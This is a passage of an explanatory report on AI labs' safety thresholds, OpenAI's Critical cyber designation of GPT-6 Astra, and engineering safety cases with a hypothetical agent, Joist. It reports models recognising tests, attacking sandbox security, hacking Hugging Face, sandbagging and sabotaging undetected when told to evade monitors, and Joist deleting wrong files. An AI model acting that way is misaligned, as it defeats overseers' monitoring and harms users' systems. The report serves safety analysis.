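The trials must also resemble real use, which is harder to arrange for a language model than for a valve, because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better. OpenAI added a similar warning to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after the model's release. It wrote that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings" and that readers should weigh it alongside signs that the model recognises tests. One of Astra's best results was an absence of observed failures. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security systems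 instead. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. If there were 100 such tests, the rule of three would still allow a rate of up to 3% in that setting alone.

### How OpenAI rewrote its thresholds

Most frontier labs now publish thresholds, partly because California and the European Union expect it. METR compared twelve companies' safety frameworks in December 2025 and found that nine had capability thresholds and nine had conditions for halting a release, but only seven explained how the company would draw out a model's full capabilities. Most of the thresholds are described in words, though METR names xAI and Magic as exceptions that rely heavily on numerical scores.

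OpenAI's thresholds are the easiest to follow over time because both main versions of its framework are public. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated four kinds of risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards. The April 2025 version kept only the high and critical levels and applied them to what a model can do before safeguards.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
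|---|---|---|
| Condition for release | Risk after safeguards is "medium" or lower | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Critical in cybersecurity (first of two conditions) | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in all software projects | It can do so in many well-protected critical systems |
| Helping anyone at all make a known biological or chemical weapon | Critical | No longer a Critical condition. Helping people with basic training is High |
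| Critical in AI research | The model can do AI research fully autonomously | It outperforms human research scientists, or makes progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |
| Persuasion | One of the four risks | Removed |
| Independent audits of test results | Promised | Outside testing when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it |

The cybersecurity threshold became easier to reach, and so more protective. No model will ever break into all software, so the first condition of 2023 might never have been met. The weapons threshold became harder to reach. The new threshold for AI research is more exact, but part of it can trigger only after several months of very fast progress, when the danger it is meant to give warning of may already have arrived.

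OpenAI had good reasons for some of these changes. In 2023 it called its thresholds speculative and expected to refine them. It also planned to measure the risk remaining after safeguards by rerunning the same tests on the protected model. A model that refuses to answer will score low on these tests, even if a user could get the answer with a clever prompt. In the 2025 version, OpenAI called this approach flawed and promised to test each safeguard directly. ailabwatch, which usually distrusts OpenAI, agreed that the old method was deeply confused.

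The new condition for release is harder to defend. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promises "stronger requirements" for sufficiently minimising risk. ailabwatch objects that the framework never states how sure the company must be that a safeguard works, so the wording could justify almost any decision. "Medium" was also vague, but the 2023 version defined it for each kind of risk, so a reviewer could compare the definition with a test result.

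OpenAI dropped its old limit shortly before it would have begun to matter. In April 2025 it explained that it had removed the lower levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its work, although "medium" had been the highest level at which it could release a model. It also wrote that its models would soon be able to create meaningful risks of severe harm. By June it was preparing safeguards for models approaching High in biology.

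*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI had removed persuasion, a risk category that had covered mass manipulation and disinformation. OpenAI argued that these harms need solutions across society and do not fit its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He argued that the need for action by society does not release the company from its own part, and the 2023 version had described a Critical model as one that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interest. Five months later, Google DeepMind instead added a threshold for harmful manipulation.

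OpenAI published a list of twelve key changes with the new version, which is better practice than COMPare found in most medical trials. The list includes the lower priority for safety drills but omits the removal of the promise of independent audits. ailabwatch writes that OpenAI had never kept that promise and calls the weaker wording more honest.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has changed more often. The first version, in September 2023, tied each level of capability to a set of protections and committed the company to pause training if the protections were not ready. Version 2.0 (October 2024) changed a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own from a threshold that automatically required stronger protections to a "checkpoint" that called for more testing. Version 2.1 (March 2025) separated two levels of ability in AI research and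 added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction.

Version 2.2 followed in May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to launch with the company's third level of protections. Under the new version, those protections no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model. Anthropic may have been right that the old requirement was excessive for this level. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a lab changed a rule to correct it or because the lab was going to miss its own deadline, and a change so close to the launch gives them reason to suspect the latter. Anthropic could have avoided this doubt by changing the rule a year earlier, or by releasing the model and admitting that it missed the old standard.

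The largest change came with version 3.0 in February 2026, when Anthropic gave up its general commitment to pause on its own. The new policy separates the steps Anthropic will take regardless of its rivals from those it thinks the whole industry should take. According to *Time*, Anthropic would now delay development only if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The company argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the world may become less safe. It also found that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft of the policy, told *Time* that without clear thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

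Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind (2025) says the third version of its framework sharpens their definitions so that the strictest measures go to the most serious threats. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels in some areas. The sharper definitions still leave a lot to judgement. One level for weapons of mass destruction, which METR quotes, applies when a model gives people with low to medium resources enough help in "reference scenarios" to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". A reader would need to know the scenarios and the scale to check whether a model had reached that level.

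### Thresholds that depend on competitors

All three companies have at some point made their commitments depend on what others do. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. From version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic allowed itself to lower its required protections if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections, and version 3.0 made competition central to the policy.

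OpenAI's clause, added in April 2025, is the most detailed. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

The reasoning is sound up to a point. If anyone can already download a model that writes working attack code, refusing to sell a similar one protects few people. But the last condition ties OpenAI's minimum to its least careful rival. Suppose one lab blocks 99% of dangerous requests, a second blocks 95% and a third blocks 20%. Under such a clause, the first two could both drop to 21% and still be more protective than the third. The only other check is the judgement about overall risk, which the company that wants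 to release the model makes itself. ailabwatch did not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rivals but still welcomed the clause, because it preferred a public announcement to a quiet reduction in safeguards.

Clauses like these are unusual in a failure criterion. A medical researcher can't register a trial plan that accepts a weaker result if a competitor's drug is bad. The comparison is a little unfair to the labs, because one company holding back may achieve nothing if others go ahead, whereas an honest trial is useful whatever other researchers do. But because of these clauses, outsiders can't predict a lab's decision from its threshold alone.

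### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

OpenAI first used its threshold for Critical cybersecurity in August 2026. Until then the threshold had been theoretical, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security rules |
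| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned training run on hold and announced a revision of its framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | Designated Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released the model to the public as GPT-6 Astra |

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI first ran Astra on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, and Astra scored 100%. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software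 that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that version too, and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it escaped from a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

These results don't prove that Astra could break into "many" critical systems, and OpenAI could have used the vagueness of that word to avoid the "Critical" label. It chose the cautious reading, and had begun to act on it in August, when it had only preliminary results. The label may also have had commercial value. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI saw sales of AI for defending against cyberattacks as a crucial source of revenue, and buyers can infer from the label that the model is exceptionally good at finding flaws.

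It is less clear what the threshold required. The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Instead, it announced new security controls in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), on the same day as the warning about Astra, and work that met them could continue. It promised the revised framework only eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI could argue that it had specified the safeguards, as the rule required. A stricter reader could answer that the rule was supposed to prevent OpenAI from writing a standard in a few days for a model that already exists.

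On 1 September, OpenAI publicly described its standard for a Critical model's safeguards and, in the same document, concluded that Astra's were good enough. The safeguards must robustly prevent criminals from misusing the model, and must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI gave test results but no pass mark. For example, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that used tricks to get help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but nobody outside the company can tell whether 85% would have delayed the launch. The improvement is big, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made eight attempts would succeed at least once about half the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has further defences behind the refusals, including classifiers and stricter limits for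 suspicious accounts.

OpenAI also limited the release, at first letting only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. It added monitoring to every task in which customers let Astra use tools, and warned that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. In training and internal tests, similar monitoring took about 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models.

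OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stressed that these conditions were artificial and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the release depended on monitoring as one of its main safeguards, and OpenAI had not published a minimum level of monitorability that a model must meet before release. If it had set that limit in advance, it would have had to either delay Astra or explain publicly why it was overriding the limit.

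The threshold does seem to have changed what OpenAI did. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) quotes a White House official as saying that the company had told the administration it planned to delay the release, and OpenAI introduced new controls on internal work within a day of the finding. It is unclear how much the threshold contributed to the other measures. OpenAI paused training for two weeks because, shortly before, another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It might have added much of the monitoring even if Astra had been harmless.

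### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

If competition is the main reason labs weaken their thresholds, they could agree on a shared one. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed this on 30 November 2026 in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how capable AI becomes relative to people, raise that limit over time, and have labs show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold.

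According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary on ai-today.org, the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, which had declined in Astra. OpenAI would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to help locate the thresholds. A model that gives the actual next words a geometric mean probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a lower perplexity means better prediction.

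A perplexity trigger would take little compute to check, and because perplexity changes smoothly, labs could see the threshold approaching. It would also be harder to argue about than a trigger based on "meaningful" help. But figures are comparable only if every lab uses the same text and corrects for differences in how models divide text into pieces, and a model that has seen the text in training will look better than it is. Perplexity also doesn't measure the ability to hack. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks, can make it much better at breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI proposes to use other tests as well, probably for reasons like these.

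In a short comment with the same title as the proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the education researcher Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair criticism of the text, which specifies neither the first threshold nor the evidence that would pass the monitoring check. Larkfield's criterion for overnight jobs is more specific. But the criticism is too harsh on the idea itself, since a limit that rises only when labs can show that their safeguards work would be a real constraint. The labs would also have to agree on who reviews the evidence and who can order a pause. If each lab reviews its own evidence, a shared threshold would leave them with the same vague wording and private judgements as before.

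## How safety cases work and what accident inquiries found

If Joist passes Larkfield's test of 3,000 overnight jobs, the committee still has to explain why passing makes Joist safe enough for 2,000 customers. A safety case sets out this explanation in writing so that other people can check it for mistakes. British engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms and aircraft for decades, and accident inquiries have examined some of them closely.

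### The parts of a safety case

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) says that safety cases build on a model of argument that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin described in the 1950s. Someone makes a claim ("Joist is safe enough") and offers data to support it ("Joist passed 3,000 overnight jobs"). A warrant connects the two, in this case that the test jobs resemble the jobs customers will run. The warrant needs its own backing, such as the fact that Larkfield drew the test jobs at random from customers' requests. People often leave the warrant unstated, so nobody checks it.

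Engineers usually draw the argument as a chart in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), with the main claim at the top, sub-claims below it and evidence at the bottom. Hawkins's example begins with the claim that an insulin pump is "adequately safe for routine use". Notes beside the claim specify the pump and define "routine use" and "adequately safe". The next level has one sub-claim for each known hazard: too much insulin, too little, and infection. The writer keeps dividing claims until evidence can support each one directly.

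Larkfield's top claim might be that Joist is safe enough to run overnight jobs for its first 2,000 customers, where "safe enough" means that it does them no serious permanent damage. The committee can't argue that Joist never deletes the wrong file, because two staff members have seen it do so. It could argue that customers can always get their files back:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
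|---|---|---|
| A full backup exists before each job starts | Logs from 3,000 trial jobs | A customer turns backups off to save money |
| Joist cannot change or delete the backups | Permission settings, and a week of attempts by two engineers | Joist finds the backup password in a customer's files |
| The backups work | Staff restored 500 of them | The trials included no very large databases |
| Customers notice a wrongful deletion before the backup expires | A report each morning lists every deleted file | Nobody reads the report |
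| Joist can do serious damage only by deleting or changing files | A HAZOP and a premortem | Joist sends confidential data to an outsider |

The argument also depends on assumptions, for example that customers will use the version of Joist that Larkfield tested. If the lab updates the model a month after launch, the committee has to check which sub-claims still hold.

Hawkins recommends separating three kinds of argument. The risk argument explains how Larkfield controls the hazard, and the table mostly belongs there. The confidence argument explains how far to trust the evidence, including whether the staff who restored the 500 backups were competent. The operational argument covers what customers must do each morning, and the people who run the system can read it without the rest. Writers who mix all three tend to produce long documents in which the reader can't find the main point.

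### How confidence shrinks

Suppose the committee is 95% confident in each of the five sub-claims. The argument depends on all five being true, and if they are independent, the chance of that is 0.95^5, or about 77%. With 20 sub-claims it would be 36%. To be 95% confident in the whole argument, the committee would need about 99% confidence in each of the five.

Sub-claims are rarely independent. For example, one careless engineer could misconfigure the backup system and make the first three false together. If five sub-claims each have a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true can be anywhere from 75% (if the errors never coincide) to 95% (if they always do).

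The 77% is the chance that the argument's premises are true, which differs from the chance that Joist is safe. If customers don't read the morning report, Joist may still never delete anything important. Even if all five sub-claims are true, Joist could still do harm if the definition of "damage" left something out. Researchers have proposed more elaborate ways to calculate confidence, but Rushby (2017) notes that Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 of them and found that such methods can produce implausible results. Larkfield should probably use the multiplication only as a warning against long chains of fairly good claims.

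### How the approach spread in Britain

Companies traditionally showed that a plant was safe by following specific design rules. After several serious accidents, critics argued that this approach gave companies little reason to think about the dangers of their own plants. Hawkins traces safety cases to a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, an explosion at a chemical factory in Flixborough in 1974 and the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988. The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965.

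Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, exploded and burned on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that the operator of every offshore installation write a safety case and submit it to a regulator. Regulations followed in 1992. Peter Wilkinson, who worked for the British offshore regulator from 1991 to 2001, explains the reasoning in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*: platforms differed so much in design, and technology changed so quickly, that nobody could write detailed rules for all of them. Cullen also wanted some fixed rules, and Britain kept these alongside safety cases.

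Under this system, the operator decides how to argue that its platform is safe, and the regulator can reject the argument. Railways, car makers, hospitals and the armed forces later adopted safety cases, but their reviewers were not always as strong as the offshore regulator.

### What the Nimrod Review found

Haddon-Cave (2013) recalled in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* that Nimrod aircraft circled over Piper Alpha in 1988 to help coordinate the rescue. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance plane, caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air and exploded a few minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed and touched a hot air duct in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

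The Ministry of Defence had required safety cases for military aircraft since 2002, and the Nimrod's was complete by March 2005. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, to find out why the safety case had not prevented the loss of Nimrod XV230, and he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009) after two years of work. Parallel Project Training reprints its executive summary as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*.

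The fatal hazard was on the list. It had a number, H73, and three organisations had a chance to deal with it.

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the analysis. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", many with only a vague recommendation for further work. H73 was both open and unclassified. At the handover meetings in 2004, the company deliberately did not tell its customer how much it had left unfinished.

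The customer was a project team at the Ministry of Defence, which had put a fairly junior person in charge. The team did not read BAE's reports carefully. When it then had to decide what to do about the remaining hazards, it rated H73 "Tolerable".

QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Its staff approved BAE's work without having read any of the reports.

Haddon-Cave thought that all three had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe, because it had flown for 30 years, and so had treated the safety case as paperwork. But BAE's predecessor had not added permanent equipment for refuelling in the air until about 1989, and the Air Force had used the planes much more heavily since the late 1990s. Most of the Nimrod's history was therefore weak evidence about the safety of an old plane that often refuelled in flight, just as Joist's one-hour tests are weak evidence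 about overnight jobs.

Earlier incidents were also evidence against the assumption. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, a hot air duct burst on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave called a missed "wake up call". In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he added that the analysts had not addressed the lack of fire suppression where fuel and hot pipes were close together. None of the people who flew or maintained the planes at their base had helped with the analysis, and very few knew it existed.

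The project took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance*. The project left the Ministry of Defence worse informed than an honest list of unfinished work would have, because it gave officials false assurance that experts had checked the aircraft.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the danger and prevented the accident. He knew where the fire had started, so hindsight may have made the danger look more obvious than it was. But the burst duct and the old leaks were on record before the analysts finished, so they had reason to take H73 seriously at the time.

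Lord Cullen also led an inquiry into a train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. Its 2001 report recorded evidence that outside consultants wrote railway safety cases that staff found hard to use. A former railway inspector testified that auditors checked whether companies followed their safety cases but seldom asked whether the safety cases were any good. Haddon-Cave found the same fault in military audits. He also listed other general faults, including giving trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones and analysing old aircraft as originally designed instead of in their current condition.

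Despite all this, he called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted the ministry to keep them. He recommended that they be short, that the organisation write them itself, and that front-line staff have a major role. He also proposed renaming them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe. At Larkfield, following his advice would mean inviting the support staff and the two people who reported deleted files to help write the case for Joist.

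### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA, thinks the problem is not limited to badly made safety cases. When she advised the US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, many people wanted the United States to adopt safety cases, and she wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) partly in response. Her first objection is confirmation bias. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe tends to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't, and so will find reasons to believe even an unsafe system is safe.

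Experiments by Koriat and colleagues support her. People who wrote reasons for their own answers did not become better calibrated, and someone writing a safety case spends months writing reasons for their own conclusion.

Leveson wants engineers to look for hazards while they can still change the design. According to a listener's account in Surfing Complexity's *All we can do is find problems*, she said in a 2020 talk that it is futile to use hazard analysis to prove that a system is safe. In a 2014 message to an engineers' mailing list, she also argued that following a required process is not subject to confirmation bias, because nobody has to choose what to show the regulator. This seems too optimistic, because an STPA or HAZOP team still decides where to draw the system's boundary and which deviations deserve attention, and a team that believes its system is safe can make those choices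 badly. Requiring a process also does not ensure that a team follows it. The Nimrod project team did not follow its own safety management plan.

### Three replies

Wilkinson answers that British and Australian offshore regulators rigorously challenge every safety case precisely because its author may have confirmation bias. The reviewers have no platform of their own to defend. He considers the Nimrod a poor test of the approach and thinks Leveson gave it too much weight. He helped to build the system he is defending, but his argument is good, since the Nimrod's independent adviser did not read the documents. Safety review at an AI lab would be closer to the Nimrod's than to the offshore regulators' if the reviewers reported to the executive who set the launch date.

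Hawkins accepts more of the criticism and changes how people write the case. In his six-stage method, the author writes one level of the argument, looks for defeaters (ways it could be wrong), and deals with them before moving on to the next level. Independent reviewers then examine the case, and the developer updates it while the system is in use. At Larkfield, the committee would write "Joist cannot change or delete the backups" and immediately ask how Joist might do it. If someone suggests that Joist could find a password, the engineers can change the product as well as the document, by moving the backups to an account that no password in the customer's files can open.

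The third reply is Assurance 2.0, a stricter method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby (2022) describe and developed. They want authors to search vigorously for defeaters, or reasons to doubt the case, and to record each one and how they resolved it, so that reviewers don't have to rediscover them. Some doubts will remain. For example, a system designed to survive two faults may one day suffer three. Authors should state these residual doubts openly and judge whether the risk is small enough to accept.

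Bloomfield and Rushby also attach probabilities only to cases that are already logically sound. By that rule, Larkfield's 77% is useless until the committee has established that the five sub-claims together imply the top claim. If Joist can leak confidential data, the fifth sub-claim is false, and greater confidence in the backups won't help.

A record of defeaters could become a formality too. An author who wants to launch can list ten weak objections, refute them all and leave out the strong one. Nemeth's experiments on dissent suggest that Larkfield should get its objections from people who actually doubt the product. Hawkins illustrates his method only with the simplified insulin pump, so there is no evidence yet that teams using it find more hazards than teams using an ordinary method.

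### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

Critics and supporters of safety cases have both made claims about accident rates that the evidence can't support. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson objects that she gave no source and that published North Sea data don't support her claim, but the statistics he cites start only in the late 1990s, several years after the regulations. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, writes that major North Sea accidents used to recur and have stopped since safety cases were introduced.

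Even if Zotov is right about the accidents, such a comparison is weak. Suppose a region used to have one disaster every ten years on average, and has none in the 15 years after a new law. If the law did nothing, the chance of 15 quiet years would be about 22%. By the rule of three, the region would need 30 years without a disaster before anyone could rule out the old rate at the usual 95% standard. A long quiet period could also have causes other than the law. After Piper Alpha, for example, companies and officials were determined to prevent another such disaster and changed much more than their documents.

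Wilkinson points out that the number of ordinary injuries at work does not track the risk of a major explosion, so a company with few injuries can still have a dangerous plant.

Most of the existing research is about opinions. A 2003 review by Vectra, a consultancy, looked at the perceived benefits and drawbacks of the British offshore regulations. As Wilkinson quotes it, there was "good support" for the view that the regulations improved how companies identified and controlled hazards, and some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before. Views were mixed on whether safety culture had improved, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. The finding about hazards is plausible, but the companies might have learned as much from a good HAZOP without a safety case.

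David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill wrote two reports for NASA on assurance cases, a broader term for arguments about safety, security and similar properties. The first (2015) describes twelve uses of assurance cases and reviews ways of evaluating them. The second, *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (2017), is the source for Buhl and colleagues' statement that most practitioners consider safety cases effective. Practitioners' opinions are limited evidence of effectiveness, since the people who approved the Nimrod's safety case were also satisfied with it.

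In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2020), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins set out supporters' claims about safety cases, including those that Rinehart and colleagues had collected. They report that researchers have written a great deal about how to structure, review and even automatically generate safety cases, but very little about whether the practice works. They also accept that confirmation bias is a credible worry. All three specialize in safety cases, so they had no obvious reason to understate the evidence. After more than half a century of use, nobody has shown whether safety cases reduce accidents.

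### The first proposals for frontier AI

AI researchers took up the idea in earnest in 2024. In March, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way for developers to argue that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage.

Their procedure has six steps, partly modelled on FMEA. The developer describes the whole system and how it will be used, lists the unacceptable outcomes, and justifies its assumptions about the setting, such as the assumption that nobody can steal the model. It then divides the system into smaller parts, assesses the risk from each part alone, and finally assesses what the parts could do together. The last step matters for agents. For example, one copy of Joist might delete a file because a duplicate exists, while a second copy deletes the duplicate for the same reason.

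Clymer and colleagues also sort the possible arguments into four categories:

| Argument | What the developer claims | Larkfield's version |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system could not cause the harm in any realistic setting | Joist cannot delete files |
| Control | Safeguards prevent the harm | Joist cannot reach the backups |
| Trustworthiness | The system could cause the harm but will not | Joist deletes only what customers tell it to |
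| Deference | A trustworthy AI adviser judges the system safe | Another model has examined Joist and approves |

The first argument is false for Joist, and the two incidents count against the third. A lab that relied on the fourth would need a separate case for trusting the adviser. This leaves control, the argument Larkfield's committee chose.

An inability argument is the simplest to make for a weak model. A team of testers works out how someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe, designs tasks that such a person would have to complete, and trains the model to do them. If it still fails, the developer argues that the model couldn't be used to cause the catastrophe. This argument requires testers who are about as inventive as all the model's future users. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on arguments further down the list as models improved, and for some risks this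 has already happened. After Astra took over a well-protected operating system in tests, OpenAI could hardly argue that the model was unable to hack. The later arguments are harder to make. Clymer and colleagues rated 16 example arguments for practicality, strength and how well they would work for very powerful systems, and none got the top rating on all three.

Buhl and colleagues focused on how a safety case could inform a decision. In their proposal, one team at the lab writes the case, another reviews it, and senior managers then decide. The lab would have to show that it had followed its safety framework and explain why a model that stays below the framework's thresholds is safe enough. This would make vague thresholds like OpenAI's somewhat harder to defend.

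They also compared safety cases with fixed rules as a basis for regulation. It makes sense to have developers justify their own methods, because they know more about their models than officials do and rules for a fast-changing technology soon go out of date. But rules are public and easier to enforce consistently. A safety case may be long, technical and partly secret, and a regulator who depends on the company for information may approve a bad one. Buhl and colleagues concluded that safety cases are worthwhile for the highest-risk systems, provided labs and regulators develop the capacity to review them.

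Both papers include a numerical limit as an illustration. Clymer and colleagues suggest a 0.1% chance of catastrophe during deployment. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, the risk is unacceptable if the system has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. If the deployment lasts a year, the first limit is 10,000 times as lenient as the second, although both limits concern disasters of similar size. No lab could confirm the stricter limit by testing alone, because by the rule of three it would need 30 million years of operation without a disaster. The developer would have to rely on argument for nearly all of its confidence, so the quality of the review matters even more than it does for an oil platform.

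### The 2026 critique from safety engineers

The AI researchers justified their proposals partly by pointing out that other dangerous industries use safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) reply that this justification works only if AI safety cases resemble the ones used in those industries, and they think the resemblance is too weak.

Feakins and colleagues mainly object that proposals for AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to deploy a finished model. In established practice, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and keep it up to date until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues draw a comparison with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and a lack of crashes in testing is only part of the evidence. An AI lab could similarly record why it removed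 material about weapons from the training data, or why it rejected a design that would have made the model's reasoning harder to read.

The comparison is a little unfair to the earlier papers. Clymer and colleagues wrote that their method could also apply to decisions about training, and Buhl and colleagues discussed using a safety case throughout a system's life, but neither developed the idea far. Labs also understand how training decisions affect behaviour much less well than aircraft engineers understand wings, so they may have to rely heavily on testing the finished model.

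Feakins and colleagues also found mistakes in the arguments themselves. One published template for AI cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but doesn't explain why the evidence is enough. Toulmin called this missing explanation the warrant. Without it, a reader would have to guess why a low score on certain hacking tests rules out every new attack.

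A third criticism concerns "risk cases". Clymer and colleagues recommend that reviewers consider a risk case alongside each safety case, as if the AI system were on trial. People trying to show that the system is dangerous would write the risk case. Feakins and colleagues object that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. They are right about the history, but the ministry's decision about a name has little bearing on the proposal for a second document. That proposal is one of the more direct answers to Leveson's worry about confirmation bias.

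Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety case for two hazards, a model that helps people make weapons of mass destruction and a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. For each hazard, they make separate arguments about what the developer does during development, at deployment and afterwards. The developer then records the remaining risk, and a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept it. In Britain, the usual standard is that a risk must be as low as reasonably practicable, which means reducing it until the effort or expense of reducing it further would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. This standard gives less guidance when the possible harm is the loss of human control over AI, because hardly any effort or expense would be grossly out of proportion to preventing it.

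Ibrahim Habli, one of the three authors, also co-wrote the 2020 paper on how little anyone knows about whether safety cases work. If established practice has no proven effect on accidents, copying it more faithfully may not make AI safer. The argument for starting early is still strong, because it doesn't depend on accident statistics. A design is easiest to change before anyone has built it. If Larkfield had begun its safety case when it was first designing Joist, the engineers could have kept the backups out of its reach from the start. With three weeks left and 2,000 customers waiting, the committee will be tempted to look for an argument that fits the product it already has.

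## Safety cases written by AI labs and how reviewers judged them

Safety engineers start a safety case while they are designing a system. Anthropic published its first one in October 2025, five months after releasing the model it covered. That was too late to affect the release, but outsiders could now check in detail why Anthropic believed the model would not cause a catastrophe. Reviewers have since examined several more Anthropic reports and a safety case from Google DeepMind. OpenAI is introducing similar documents for training its most capable models, and wants a colleague to argue against each one.

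### Nine ways Claude Opus 4 could cause a catastrophe

In its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic (2025) argues that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 is "very low, but not completely negligible". The report defines sabotage as harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It excludes harm that people deliberately cause with the model. Anthropic's policy did not require such a report for a model of Opus 4's ability, so the company wrote it as practice for more powerful models.

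Anthropic deliberately called its document a "risk report" rather than a "safety case". Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, explains that in other industries a safety case implies rigorous methods and decades of accident statistics, which AI safety lacks. Bowman, who worked on the report at Anthropic, still thinks it is the first document from a frontier lab that could reasonably be called a safety case addressing the risk of a model escaping human control.

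The team originally planned to argue separately that the model could not commit catastrophic sabotage, that it would not try to, and that staff would catch it if it did try. A catastrophe would then require all three arguments to fail. According to Bowman, none was strong enough. Without monitoring, current models can already do "a lot of quite scary things". Tests of whether a model would attempt sabotage cannot rule out that something unusual in one conversation will change its behaviour. No frontier lab had enough monitoring to be sure of catching sabotage.

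The team instead listed nine things that Opus 4 might do to set up a later catastrophe:

1. Do slightly worse work across safety research in general.
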